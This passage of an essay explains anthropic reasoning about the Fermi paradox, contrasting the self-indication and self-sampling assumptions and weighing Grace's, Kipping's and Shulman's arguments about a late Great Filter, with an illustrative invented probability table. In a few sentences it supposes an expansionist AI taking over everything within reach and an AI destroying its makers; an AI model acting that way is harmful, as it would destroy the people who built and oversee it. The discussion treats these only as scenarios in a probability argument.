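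One objection to *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* is that much of its result comes from a single quantity, the rate at which life begins, which it allows to vary over a vast number of orders of magnitude. A biologist who thinks life starts fairly easily on any wet, rocky planet would choose a much narrower range and get many more civilisations. The calculation can't settle whether that biologist is right. It shows that an empty galaxy shouldn't surprise us, given how little we know, but our ignorance isn't a reason to think life is rare.

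The calculation also leaves out the fact that we exist. Some philosophers think this is strong evidence that civilisations are common.

### What we can infer from our own existence

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and creates one person if it lands heads, or 100 people if it lands tails, each in an identical room. You wake up in one of these rooms. According to the self-indication assumption, or SIA, you should favour possibilities in proportion to how many people they contain in your situation, so tails is 100 times as likely as heads. Under a rival principle, the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from the people who actually exist. Everyone wakes up in such a room either way, so you have learned nothing about the coin, and heads and tails are still equally likely.

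Katja Grace applied the self-indication assumption (SIA) to the Great Filter in 2010. If the filter is late, many more civilisations reach our stage than if it is early, so SIA favours a late filter.

SIA doesn't favour every kind of late disaster equally. An AI that expands either stops other civilisations from arising or is visible to those that do, so fewer observers see an empty sky. The table gives an invented example with three possibilities that start out equally likely. In the third, 1,000 civilisations would have reached our stage, but the first AIs spread so quickly that only ten get there and see an empty sky.

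| Possibility | Civilisations at our stage that see an empty sky | Probability according to SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Early filter | 1 | 0.1% |
| Late filter that leaves nothing to see | 1,000 | 98.9% |
| Common civilisations and expansionist AI | 10 | 1.0% |

Grace concluded that we should worry more about late filters in general and less about an AI that would take over everything within reach. This conclusion is stronger than Lewis's, who allowed that expansionist AI might still be our greatest danger if intelligent life is almost unique to Earth. SIA makes that possibility very unlikely too, because a universe with so little intelligent life contains few observers. An AI that destroyed its makers and did not expand would belong in the second row of the table, so SIA gives us no reason to worry less about it.

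Kipping also uses SIA but concludes instead that the universe is most likely to be about 63 per cent full. Kipping assumes that the number of expansions rises in proportion to the number of civilisations. More civilisations mean more observers at first, but eventually their expansions leave too little room for new ones, and the number of observers is highest when X equals 1. Grace's argument lets the share of civilisations that expand vary. SIA then favours a late filter, meaning a universe with a great many civilisations, almost none of which expand. Hanson and colleagues also note that SIA favours a higher ratio of quiet civilisations to grabby ones.

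Shulman objected that this use of SIA proves far too much. An advanced civilisation or AI might run simulations of whole societies, including societies at our stage. Suppose there is a one in a million chance that simulated observers like us outnumber the original ones by a billion to one. SIA multiplies that chance by a billion, which makes it about 1,000 times as likely as the possibility that there are no simulations. Anyone who accepts SIA should therefore be almost certain of living in a simulation.

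The Great Filter argument then becomes much weaker. In a simulation, the sky contains whatever the simulation's makers put there, so an empty sky is poor evidence about what happens to real civilisations. A simulation would also mean that at least one civilisation, or its AI, had survived long enough to build enormously powerful computers. We could count only observers on real planets, but SIA itself gives us no reason to do that. People who reject SIA because of its implications also have to give up Grace's argument that the filter is probably late and probably not an expansionist AI.
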